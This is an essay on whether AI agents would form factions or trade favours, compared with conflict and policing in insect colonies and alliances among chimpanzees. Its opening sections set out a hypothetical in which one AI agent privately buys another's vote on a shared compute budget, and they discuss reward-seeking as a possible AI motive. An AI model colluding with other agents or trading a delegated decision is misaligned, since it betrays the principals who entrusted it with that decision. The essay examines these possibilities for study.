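# Would advanced AI systems behave politically? Factions, bribery and the limits of the comparison with humans

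## What would count as political behaviour in a machine

An AI agent is an AI model run over many steps, with tools and messages, so that it can complete a whole task instead of answering a single question. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, which often have to share resources. Suppose five agents at one firm have a fixed budget of computing time and vote each morning on how to divide it. Before one vote, the agent that writes software privately offers to tidy the files of the agent that checks data in return for its vote. The data agent accepts, and the software agent gets the largest share.

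Human political behaviour includes forming factions, buying support and struggling for position. Intelligence may produce this behaviour, but so may conflicting interests, the usefulness of allies and an inherited appetite for rank, and a machine could have some of these without the others. Many people expect more capable machines to behave more politically because humans are the most intelligent animals and behave this way, but that inference holds only if intelligence is the cause.

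### Influence, support and factions

Political behaviour is action meant to gain, keep or block influence over a group's decisions when its members' interests partly conflict. The conflict must be partial because if the five agents all wanted the same division of the budget, the message would only be advice on how to get there, and if they had nothing in common, they would have no joint decision to influence. Van der Dennen (2011), in *The Biopolitics of Primates*, quotes a similar idea from biology, that politics should appear wherever "conflicts of interest exist among cooperating organic units".

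Scholars disagree about what counts as political behaviour. The primatologist De Waal (1998), in *At least Nixon kept his nuts*, uses the political scientist Harold Lasswell's formula, "who gets what, when, and how", by which chimpanzees clearly qualify. The political scientist Glendon Schubert would limit the term to groups of more than a hundred without kinship ties, which De Waal complains excludes most social animals. An article in The Conversation applies the term even to bacteria, which release chemical signals and act together once enough of the signal has built up. Watts (2010), in *Dominance, Power, and Politics in Nonhuman and Human Primates*, warns against using the term so broadly and keeps it for species whose members know something about the relationships between others in their group.

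The words "meant to" in the definition are awkward to apply to machines, but they need not imply consciousness. For the purpose of prediction, an agent means to gain influence if it adjusts its behaviour to get it. The software agent does this when the data agent refuses and it raises its offer or tries a different voter. A bacterium releasing a chemical does not adjust its behaviour to gain influence.

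The favour in the example is a side payment, a benefit given to another agent in return for its support. Side payments make sense where nobody can take the support by force. Watts calls the advantage this gives to whoever can grant or withhold support "leverage". The data agent has leverage because it controls its own vote.

The two agents form a coalition, which is two or more agents acting together to get an outcome that none could get alone. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* notes that zoologists usually use the word more narrowly, for two or more animals acting jointly against a third. They call it an alliance when the same partners do this repeatedly. A faction is a lasting subgroup whose members back one another against others in the same group. One bargain over one morning's budget does not make the two agents a faction, but they would begin to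 look like one if they still voted together a month later, even on questions where one of them had nothing to gain. Madison (1787), in *Federalist 10*, made harm part of the definition, requiring that the members' common passion or interest run against the rights of other citizens or the good of the community. The neutral definition is more useful here because a faction of machines might do no harm, or even some good.

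### When a favour is a bribe

Whether the software agent bribed the data agent depends on what the data agent's vote was for. In *Bribery and Business*, Drake (2021) finds that philosophers' accounts of bribery share three elements: payment, intention and wrongdoing. The payment need not be money, and an offer is enough. In one of Drake's examples, a business person offers a politician free consulting in exchange for altered votes. The briber must also intend the wrongdoing, and so must be aware that the act would be improper.

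Philosophers disagree about what kind of wrong bribery involves. Some accept any improper act. Others require that the bribed person be acting on behalf of a principal and betray that principal's interest. Still others require a breach of the duties of a particular office or role, which need not be public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Corruption* gives the example of a boxer whom a bettor pays to throw a fight.

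For machines it helps to keep the role in the definition. Bribery, strictly, is a side payment to someone entrusted with a decision, to make them decide against their duty. Suppose the firm told each agent to secure as much computing time as it could for its own task. The data agent may then trade its vote as it likes, and the favour is a side payment and nothing worse. Suppose instead that the firm told all five to vote for whichever request would help the firm most. Now the data agent holds its vote in trust, and if the software agent knows this and wants the vote regardless of merit, the same message is a bribe. (Had it threatened to scramble the files unless it got the vote, that would be closer to extortion.)

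Animals can bribe only in a loose sense. A male chimpanzee may tolerate an ally's mating in return for backing in fights, but nobody entrusted the ally with that backing, so the ally betrays no duty by trading it. AI agents fit the strict definition better than apes do, since they mostly act on behalf of someone who gave them a task. Whether a machine can have moral duties matters little if the duty in question is just the one that comes with the task. The agent breaches that duty when it accepts a benefit for turning a delegated decision against the person who delegated it.

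### How developers make a model and run it as an agent

The agents in the example run on a language model, which develops differently from any animal. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its responses depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training, in which a model processes an enormous body of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the task is to predict what comes next. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's errors, and nobody writes in a desire for rank at any point.

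Still, a system must learn a good deal about human manoeuvring to predict human writing well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from one of Anthropic's Claude models that had only been pre-trained. The model completed a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David, who wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model had to represent what each of them wanted and what David stood to gain.

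Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. The score may come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program works. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model has learned to portray, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If this is roughly right, an assistant's inclinations come partly from the people in its training text. Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the apparent default, which developers need not work to instil.

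Developers turn a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, software that gives the model tools such as a web browser and returns the results so that it can choose its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such agents as having four parts: perception, planning, memory and execution. Memory is particularly relevant to politics because an agent that keeps no record from one day to the next can strike a bargain but will struggle to maintain a faction.

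Since a trained model is a file of numbers, a company can run many agents from it at once, and these agents are called copies. Copies start with the same dispositions but come to have different instructions, messages and memories, so the software agent and the data agent could well be copies of each other. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents, and point out that a cluster of AIs may have identical goals, competing goals or a mix of the two.

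Conitzer (2019) observed in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that where one agent ends and the next begins is partly for designers to decide. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent places to draw the line, including the weights, the running instance, the collective of instances, and the character. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that the way an AI's identity is framed can influence its behaviour. Two copies have much less to bargain about if each treats the pair as a single agent.

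### What an agent is after

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Here, "wants" means only that the agent steers towards an outcome, changing its methods if necessary. Computing time is the obvious instrumental goal for a machine because, as Arbel and colleagues remark, an AI cannot run without it.

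Goals also differ in whom they are about. A self-regarding goal concerns the agent's own fate or score, and two copies that hold it can be rivals. Two copies with the goal "the firm's program should work" want the same thing, but two copies with the goal "my score should be high" want different outcomes, because "my" refers to a different agent in each case. AI researchers take seriously the possibility that training could produce self-regarding goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats the pursuit of reward as a natural hypothesis about AI motives, because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have reason to compete with its copies.

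Agents that share a goal about the world can still come into conflict. Two agents may want exactly the same house built, but each may try to control the materials if neither can tell whether the other is competent.

### Three routes to the same bargain

The software agent might have sent its message on the morning of the vote because it has a drive, a built-in tendency to want something, such as rank or its group's success, whether or not that serves any other goal. It might have calculated that more computing time would help it finish its program. Or it might have copied human behaviour, either because its training text contains many examples of people trading favours before votes or because someone told it to behave that way.

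An observer who sees only the message cannot tell what motive is behind it. The forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once an AI is in use, depending on its motive.

One way to separate these explanations is to remove the incentive. The firm could buy so much computing time that every agent has more than it can use, tell the agents so, and hold the vote anyway. An agent with a drive for rank would keep canvassing, and would even give up something it needs in order to come first. An agent that was calculating its advantage would stop, because it would no longer gain anything from the vote. An agent that reproduces human conduct may keep campaigning with nothing at stake, because there are still candidates and ballots to prompt it. The reverse test is to restore the scarcity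 but remove everything that resembles an election, so that the agents only submit numbers to a formula they can influence together. The calculating agent should then start bargaining again, while the imitating agent should gradually stop without its cues. The agent with a drive for rank would keep competing if it could still see a ranking in the numbers.

Neither test is conclusive. A calculating agent may keep its allies when resources are plentiful because it expects shortage to return. The routes can also overlap. A model might pick up a habit of lobbying from text, and if that habit then scored well in reinforcement learning, it might come to work just like a drive.

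Instructions are the easiest source of political behaviour to overlook. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulation of legislative politics, an agent playing an interest group reads in its prompt that it may promise money to legislators' campaign funds in exchange for yes votes. The prompt also includes what passing the bill is worth to the group and a request for an offer to each legislator. If the agent replies with a list of prices, this shows that it can work out how to buy votes, but very little about whether it would think of doing so unprompted. The same question applies to experiments that provide political institutions from the start, such as *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where candidates for manager may send voters private offers of a deal.

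### Why look at insects and primates

Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*, argues that intelligence is one human attribute among others and implies no goals of its own. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic but cannot set itself goals. This shows that a simple device can have intelligence without goals, but it leaves open how a capable agent that already has goals would behave. Animals offer some evidence on that question, because individual intelligence and social complexity do not vary together across species.

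Insect colonies are elaborate societies whose members have little intelligence. Honeybees, for example, choose a new nest site without a leader by dancing for rival sites until one has enough support. If conflicts of interest also arise inside such colonies, intelligence cannot be the cause. Chimpanzees are intelligent and form alliances, keeping track of who supports whom, so studying them can show what intelligence adds once a conflict exists.

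Some biologists think that politics led to human intelligence. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes this "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, in which intense competition for social and reproductive success drove the growth of the human brain, and coalitions were among the most powerful means of competing. If so, the fact that humans are both intelligent and political is little evidence about whether an intelligence that arose another way would be political. Even among primates, intelligence and politics are only loosely linked. The muriquis of south-eastern Brazil, large monkeys that live in big groups, have no dominance hierarchy, and males wait in line to mate.

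Both comparisons are limited because natural selection shaped the dispositions of bees and chimpanzees through reproduction, while a model gets its dispositions from text and scores. Yet developers now face a problem that also arose in animal evolution, which is how to get many separate actors to serve one group. Copies of a model begin more alike than sister bees do, and insect colonies give some idea of how much such likeness can reduce conflict.

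## Conflict and policing in insect colonies

A honeybee colony has up to 50,000 workers, all daughters of one queen. They feed her young, clean the nest and gather food, and hardly any of them raise offspring of their own. But they have functioning ovaries, and now and then a worker lays an egg. Another worker usually eats it.

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) defines conflict in terms of inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's own offspring plus its effect on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Two parties are in conflict when different outcomes would maximise their inclusive fitness. Natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more copies of an insect's genes, and an insect's "interest" is whatever outcome would do that, whether or not the insect understands it. Unlike the cells of one body, which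 have the same genes apart from mutations, the members of an insect family differ genetically and so have different interests.

### How relatedness divides a colony

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours giving up some of one's own reproduction to help a relative. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) gives the rule as rb > c, where c is the reproduction the helper gives up, b is the reproduction the recipient gains, and r is relatedness, the degree to which two animals share genes through common descent, beyond the population average. Suppose a worker gives up two offspring to help a relative raise five more. If r is 0.5, rb is 2.5 and selection favours helping, but if r is 0.25, rb is only 1.25 and selection favours keeping the two offspring.

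Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual way of determining sex, which complicates calculations of relatedness. A fertilised egg becomes a female, with one set of chromosomes from each parent. An unfertilised egg becomes a male, with a single set from his mother and no father. In most species workers cannot mate, but they can still lay unfertilised eggs, so a worker can have sons. Because a male has only one set of chromosomes, he passes the same genes to every daughter.

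A worker might help to raise three kinds of male. Her relatedness to each is the share of her genes that he is expected to carry by descent.

Her own son receives half of her genes, so the figure is 0.5.

The queen's son is a worker's brother. Half of the worker's genes came from the queen, and her brother has an even chance of having inherited each of those. Her relatedness to him is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, however many males the queen mated with.

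Calculating a worker's relatedness to another worker's son takes two steps. The first is to find the relatedness between the two workers. They share 0.25 of their genes through the queen. If the queen mated with k males who each fathered an equal share of her daughters, the two workers have a 1/k chance of having the same father, in which case they also share the entire half of their genes that came from him. Their relatedness is therefore 0.25 + 0.5/k. The second step is to halve this, because the other worker passes on half of her genes to her son. The worker's relatedness to that son is therefore 0.125 + 0.25/k.

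| Males the queen mated with (k) | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to any other males in the colony, so every worker has something to gain from laying eggs. How she should treat other workers' eggs depends on k, the number of males the queen mated with. Her average relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.125 + 0.25/k to other workers' sons, so she is less related to other workers' sons only when k is greater than 2. If the queen mated once, a worker does better by raising her sisters' sons than her brothers. With two mates, it makes no difference. With ten, which is about the number for a honeybee queen, each worker gains by laying eggs herself and destroying other workers' eggs.

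Males that mate with the same queen rarely father equal shares of her daughters, so biologists use an effective number of mates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If a queen mates with three males and one of them fathers 80% of her daughters while the others father 10% each, the effective number is about 1.5. If only relatedness mattered, we would expect her workers not to destroy one another's eggs.

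### How workers police one another

Policing is action by group members that stops other members from serving their own interests at the group's expense. When a honeybee worker lays an egg, other workers inspect it and eat it, usually within hours. They appear to recognize these eggs by smell. In the ants where biologists have studied this most closely, an established queen's eggs carry hydrocarbons that workers' eggs lack. Workers are less likely to destroy a worker's egg if an experimenter has coated it with those hydrocarbons. Some species attack the worker that laid the egg instead of destroying the egg. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), certain ants mutilate a worker they catch laying.

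*Male Production*, a university lecture by Ratnieks, describes the experiment that revealed egg-eating in honeybees. In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies. They put both kinds in neighbouring cells of a third hive, behind a grid that kept that hive's queen away. An hour later many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, but the queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies they tested showed this difference. Visscher also bred colonies in which half of any workers' sons would have an unusual colour, and estimated from thousands of males that only about one in a thousand was a worker's son.

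In species with small colonies, the queen often does the policing herself. One queen could never check the eggs of 50,000 workers, but the workers can check each other's, because the number of possible police grows with the number of possible offenders. Where the queen polices, the conflict can turn violent. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* describes a late "competition phase" in colonies of a related bumblebee, when the queen and workers eat eggs and attack each other, and workers sometimes kill the queen.

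Kinship alone cannot explain the workers' restraint, but policing can. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated how many workers would lay if nobody interfered. Each additional layer produces a share of the males but deprives the colony of her labour, so above a certain proportion of layers, laying stops being worthwhile. In a large colony that proportion is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness among workers. The result is 14% for a queen with one mate, 33% for two and 54% for ten. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% of workers lay. Policing can account for the difference, since a worker whose eggs almost never survive gives up her labour for almost no gain.

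Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) looked for the same effect across nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, policing reduced the relative survival of workers' eggs by only 41%, and 32% of workers had active ovaries. In the honeybee, the reduction was 98%, and 0.07% of workers had active ovaries. The other species mostly fell between these two, along the same trend.

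Calling this deterrence can be misleading, because honeybee workers eat the egg and leave the worker that laid it alone, so no individual bee learns from being punished. Over many generations, selection has reduced the tendency to lay in species where laying rarely produces offspring.

### When the queen dies

If a honeybee colony loses its queen and fails to replace her, its workers stop policing each other. There are no more queen's eggs to favour, and the colony cannot survive without new workers anyway. About 40% of the workers lay eggs, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe these final weeks as inefficient, because workers lay more eggs than the colony can rear and the laying workers waste time fighting each other.

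Wenseleers and Ratnieks found that in colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs when they were more closely related. In queenless colonies, which come close to showing what kinship does without enforcement, fewer laid eggs when they were more closely related. The researchers' explanation is that close kinship makes workers less selfish but also weakens selection for policing, and policing has the larger effect while the queen is alive.

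Ten species is a small sample, and the effect of losing the queen varied among them. In common wasps, the proportion of workers with active ovaries rose from 1% to about 30%. In two of the tree-nesting wasps, whose workers are more closely related to each other, it hardly changed from about 8% in one and 12% in the other.

Policing also selects for workers that can evade it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape detection, possibly because the eggs chemically mimic a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species sneak their eggs into other colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped.

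### Does relatedness explain policing?

The table above implies that workers should police when their queen has mated with more than two males and should otherwise tolerate each other's sons. Biologists widely accepted this until Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested it broadly. The rival explanation was that policing keeps the colony efficient. A worker who lays eggs does less foraging and brood care, and a colony with many laying workers produces more male larvae than it can feed. If these losses are large enough, workers benefit from policing however many mates the queen had.

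Hammond and Keller gathered genetic data on the parentage of males in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps) and corrected for the tendency of closely related species to resemble each other. The proportion of males that were workers' sons did not vary with relatedness as the theory predicted. If anything, the trend was slightly in the opposite direction, though it was not statistically significant. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that efficiency was an important cause of policing and probably the main source of differences between species.

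That is strong evidence against relatedness as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for efficiency, because the study did not measure how much workers' egg-laying harmed the colonies. The study also counted males, and a shortage of workers' sons could mean either that workers destroyed the eggs or that no workers laid them. At most seven species were in the group where relatedness favours policing, compared with 43 in the other group.

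Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a second comparative study, covering 109 species. According to Ratnieks's summary, workers policed in all seven of the studied species in which they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the 34 in which they were not. In the genetic data, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in the 15 species where relatedness favoured the queen's sons, compared with an average of 14% in 75 species where it favoured workers' sons. Both differences remained after Wenseleers and Ratnieks corrected for common ancestry among the species.

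The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the larger one, the share of males that were workers' sons varied a hundredfold with relatedness, but even where relatedness favoured workers' sons, 86% of males were the queen's. This is partly because queens police too, as they did in 30 of those 34 species. So relatedness helps to explain why workers' sons are almost absent from some species, but something else must explain why they are a minority in nearly all of them.

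Comparisons between species can mislead, because honeybees and bumblebees differ in much more than how often their queens mate. A better test is a single species in which some queens mate once and others several times. The Saxon wasp seemed to provide one. In 2000 Foster and Ratnieks reported that its workers policed only under queens with several mates, but they had just nine colonies. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, collected 23 colonies in Denmark, of which 11 still had a queen, and found no link between policing and the queen's number of mates. The share of males that were workers' sons depended instead on how far the nest had developed and where in it the males grew up. Workers' sons made up 57% of the males in small cells and 10% of those in large ones. The workers probably could not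 tell from body chemistry how many fathers the colony had. The Danish wasps may differ from those in the first study, but the best evidence from within a species no longer supports the relatedness explanation.

Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, held relatedness constant. They studied a carpenter ant whose queens mate once, and gave workers' eggs to the same colonies at different stages of growth. When a colony had 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of the eggs were still there a day later. Once it had more than a thousand, none were. Relatedness had not changed, so it cannot account for the difference. Moore and Liebig suggest that in a young colony, which may easily fail, a worker's best chance of passing on her genes is to help it grow, so there is nothing to police. They also offer a second explanation, which they could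 not rule out. A young queen's eggs smell like a worker's, so ants that ate eggs with that smell would eat hers too.

Workers also police one another in at least one clonal species, where they all have the same genes. Relatedness alone can't explain this, but policing makes sense if egg-laying at the wrong time wastes the colony's labour. Policing is therefore not proof of rivalry within a colony.

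### Why the threshold is fragile

The rule that policing needs a queen with more than two mates depends on an assumption that is almost never true. *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) models a mutation that makes workers police. While the mutation is rare, whether it spreads depends on two kinds of colony. In one, one of the queen's k mates carries the mutation, so 1/k of the workers police. In the other, the queen herself carries one copy, so half of the workers police.

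Let p(z) be the proportion of males that are the queen's sons when a proportion z of workers police. If policing has no effect on how many offspring the colony produces, the mutation spreads when p(1/2) > p(1/k). Since p(z) increases with z, this holds when 1/2 > 1/k, which means k > 2, the same condition as in the old result.

But policing takes time, kills potential offspring, and may save the colony from raising a surplus of males. These effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly, and even a small net effect can decide whether policing spreads, as two made-up examples show. Suppose that the queen mates once, and that 90% of the colony's males are her sons when half the workers police and 100% when they all do. According to the full condition that Olejarz and colleagues derive, policing will spread if it raises the colony's output by just 2%. Now suppose that she mates three times, and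 that 80% of the males are her sons when a third of the workers police. Policing will then fail to spread if it lowers output by 2%.

Olejarz and colleagues also object to how biologists have interpreted the field evidence. Workers police in every species studied so far whose queens mate with several males, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. Researchers count policing in the first group as support for the relatedness theory and explain policing in the second by efficiency, so no likely observation would count against the theory. Reliable measurements of how policing affects a colony's output would help settle the matter, but few exist.

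### Family lines that take more than their share

Egg-laying sets each worker against all the others. A faction would be a smaller group of workers who side with one another, and a colony with ten fathers seems to contain ten possible factions. Each is a patriline, a group of sisters who share a father as well as a mother. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75 and half-sisters only 0.25, so a worker who feeds the larvae would gain a great deal if the next queen came from her own patriline.

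Bourke reports that workers have a motive to favour full sisters over half-sisters, but that this potential conflict does not break out because they cannot reliably tell the two apart inside the colony.

Most larvae would pass on more of their genes by becoming queens than by becoming workers. In honeybees, the adults prevent this by controlling the food. Only larvae in special cells, about one in 10,000, get enough of the right diet to become queens. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* seal all their larvae into identical cells and cannot ration their food afterwards. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated that about 20% of the females in such a species should become queens if left to themselves, and up to 20% do. The workers kill all but the one or two queens the colony needs each year.

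Some family lines of leafcutter ants still produce more than their share of queens. Hughes and Boomsma (2008), in *Genetic royal cheats in leaf-cutting ant societies*, found this bias in about a fifth of patrilines, because their larvae were prone to develop into queens. These "royal" lines were rare, both in the population and within each colony. Hughes told Live Science that if too many of a colony's queens came from one line, the other ants would notice and might act against them, so males with royal genes have probably evolved to spread their offspring over many colonies. Nobody seems to have watched ants suppress a royal line, so this is an inference from the lines' rarity. The cause of the bias is also uncertain. Frost, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Genotypes and phenotypes in a Wolbachia-ant symbiosis*, found no link to a common bacterial infection, but they studied only five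 colonies and might have missed one.

The members of a royal patriline share an interest and benefit from it, but they are not a faction because they do nothing for one another. Each larva grows in a way that favours itself, and the line's success is the sum of these individual advantages.

Even a colony of clones can produce freeloaders if one of them mutates. Trible, Chandra and colleagues (2023) discovered a mutant strain of a clonal ant in which would-be workers develop features of queens (*A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*). These mutants depend on ordinary workers in other colonies to survive.

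### Peace inside a supercolony and war at its borders

Argentine ants seem to avoid conflict within very large groups. In California they live in supercolonies, which are networks of nests whose workers mix freely. The largest stretches about 600 miles along the coast. Moffett (2019) notes that an ant carried from one part of it to another joins the local workers after at most a brief inspection. The same ant would be killed a few centimetres over the border in another supercolony's territory.

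These borders run for kilometres. The biologist Melissa Thomas collected the dead every week along short stretches of the border around a small supercolony north of San Diego, and estimated that the fighting there had killed at least 15 million workers in six months (Seethaler, 2006, *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*).

Genetic differences predicted which ants fought, but distance between nests and obvious features of the environment did not. Ants left others from their own supercolony alone, which were very similar to them genetically, and fought the genetically distinct ants of neighbouring supercolonies. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports that the borders stay sharp and violent even where ants on both sides eat the same food, which rules out diet as the main cause. Workers that have already met the enemy attack more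 readily the next time.

Thomas attributes the peace within a supercolony to the ants being so alike that workers cannot tell nestmates from strangers, so it need not reflect loyalty. The peace also benefits the ants, because nests that do not have to defend themselves against each other can put more workers into finding food and raising young. In South America, where the ants come from, supercolonies are only 25 to 500 metres across and compete with one another more often. That competition may help to keep them cooperative, because a supercolony overrun by selfish mutants would tend to lose.

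Two supercolonies are more like countries at war than factions, because they don't belong to a larger group or have a joint decision to fight over. They resemble factions in that each is united internally and hostile to outsiders.

### What carries over to machines

Conflict and policing don't require much intelligence, and some of this behaviour occurs in organisms without a brain. *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* (Bonato, Dadda and Castiello, 2025) describes a soil bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells gather when food runs out. Some of the cells become spores and the others die. Certain mutants do less than their share of the signalling and form more than their share of the spores, although they do badly when grown on their own. So the fact that intelligent animals cheat and coerce one another is weak evidence that intelligence causes this behaviour.

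The insects' behaviour may not count as political. A bee that eats an egg reacts to what is on the egg's surface, and there is no sign that she is trying to influence who inherits the colony. Her behaviour was shaped by natural selection, whereas a political animal adjusts its own behaviour to the situation. The insects' limited abilities also make the comparison less reassuring. Honeybee patrilines would have good reason to form factions, but they fail to do so because they cannot recognise their own members. More capable animals might succeed, so intelligence could worsen a conflict it did not create.

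Insect colonies show that groups can hold together in different ways. The workers in a young carpenter ant colony apparently leave reproduction to the queen because they all need the colony to grow. Honeybee workers are less closely related to one another than the workers of most wasp species and have more reason to compete, yet far fewer of them lay eggs, because other workers would eat the eggs. A group of AI agents could likewise be orderly because its members want the same thing or because they keep one another in check. An observer might not be able to tell which until the checks failed, as they do when a honeybee queen dies.

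The comparison fails on the question of what the members want. Hamilton's rule works for insects because selection has shaped them to pass on their genes. An AI model has no genes and, by default, no stake in reproducing, so b and c have no values. In an incident in July 2026, some AI agents gave up their own tasks for the sake of others, and no calculation about offspring could explain why. There is no obvious value for r either, because copies of one model, however much they resemble clones, can still be rivals if their goals are self-regarding. A biologist can predict a good deal about a colony from the number of males its queen mated with, but a developer would have to find out what each agent wants.

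## Alliances and favours among chimpanzees and other apes

Chimpanzees recognise one another individually, so they can choose allies and drop them, whereas a honeybee worker cannot side with her full sisters because she cannot tell them from her half-sisters. The classic record of chimpanzees choosing and dropping allies comes from Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. The book *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) covers most of the events, and *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (de Waal, 1986) summarises them and describes how they ended.

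### Three males at Arnhem

The colony had four adult males, nine adult females and their young, and spent most of the year on an island of nearly a hectare. Three of the males competed for the top rank. Yeroen, the oldest, held it at first. Luit ranked second, and Nikkie was much younger than either. Observers could tell rank by the pant-grunt, a submissive sound that only one member of any pair makes to the other.

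In the summer of 1976 Luit stopped pant-grunting to Yeroen and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females defended Yeroen. Nikkie never took on Yeroen himself, but he helped Luit against the females, and after several months Yeroen submitted to Luit and later to Nikkie.

Luit and Nikkie then competed every day to sit with and groom Yeroen, the fallen leader, each trying to keep the other away from him. After about a year Yeroen sided with Nikkie. Almost all the females supported Luit by then, but they could not protect him from two adult males fighting together, and Nikkie became the alpha, or top-ranking, male.

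Yeroen could no longer win the top rank, but his choice of ally decided who held it. Luit was strong enough to control either rival alone, so he would have owed a partner very little. Nikkie could not control Luit without help, so he depended on Yeroen and had to share the benefits with him. De Waal calls this the paradox that "strength is weakness", because the strongest of three rivals tends to drive the other two together. In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, he says that size and strength generally predict rank poorly among chimpanzees, because the male with the most supporters usually wins.

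Yeroen's share of the benefits was access to females. When Nikkie or Luit approached a fertile female, Yeroen called on the other to help keep him away. In Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either of them.

This stopped working at the end of 1978, when Luit and Nikkie no longer helped Yeroen against each other. In 1979 a student, Fred Ruoff, recorded which of the three males made threatening displays together. Luit and Nikkie made 14% of these joint displays on ordinary days and 30% when the colony had fertile females. Yeroen now mated less than either of them. On 4 July 1980 Luit began to climb towards a fertile female in a tree, and Yeroen screamed and held out his hand to Nikkie for support. Nikkie walked away, and Yeroen jumped on him from behind and bit him in the back.

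Two days later Yeroen and Nikkie injured each other badly in the cage where the three males slept. Luit had only one scratch and took the top rank, apparently without having fought for it. He kept it for ten weeks, until the other two attacked him one night in September. He lost several toes and both testicles, and died the next evening after more than three hours of surgery. Nobody saw the attack. De Waal infers that the two males acted together, because Luit was at least as strong as Nikkie, yet Nikkie was unhurt and Yeroen had only superficial cuts. Nikkie then regained the top rank, with Yeroen as his ally.

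Even that alliance did not last. In 1984 Yeroen joined the fourth male, Dandy, against Nikkie, who drowned trying to cross the moat. With Nikkie gone, Yeroen and Dandy became rivals. De Waal recalls that a year later, when the colony watched a film in which Nikkie appeared life-sized on the wall, Dandy ran screaming to Yeroen and jumped into his lap.

De Waal regards the arrangement between Yeroen and Nikkie as a "deal" in which Yeroen gave support in return for mating opportunities, which would make it a side payment. But Yeroen may not have thought of it as an agreement. An ape that stayed close to a partner while this brought him matings, and turned on him when it stopped, would behave in much the same way. The males also lived on an island they could not leave, which may have made their struggle more intense. However, an observer at another site saw an older wild male switch sides in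 a similar way.

However much Yeroen understood, he adjusted his behaviour to keep his influence. This took some intelligence, because he had to keep track of the other two's relationship with each other as well as with him. But rank and mating were worth having for reasons much older than intelligent apes, so his intelligence does not explain why he wanted influence.

### Does meat buy support?

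Meat would be a more obvious reward than tolerance. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and others usually beg the male with the carcass for a piece, so he can choose whom to favour. Nishida and colleagues (1992) asked whether an alpha male in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania used meat to hold a coalition together. Hockings, Humle and colleagues (2007) write in *Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit* that long-term records from Mahale suggest alpha males do this, because they never share with potential rivals such as the second-ranking male or younger adult males.

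We would expect that pattern if the alpha were trading meat for support, but also if he just disliked having rivals nearby while he ate. The evidence for a trade would be better if males who received meat then backed him more often in fights, or if they deserted him when the meat stopped.

The most detailed study of what chimpanzees get in exchange for meat is *Wild Chimpanzees Exchange Meat for Sex on a Long-Term Basis* (Gomes and Boesch, 2009). Gomes and Boesch followed a community of 49 chimpanzees in Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, including five adult males and eight females who were fertile at some point in the study. They recorded 90 successful hunts, 262 occasions on which a male let a female have meat (excluding thefts) and, by coincidence, 262 matings.

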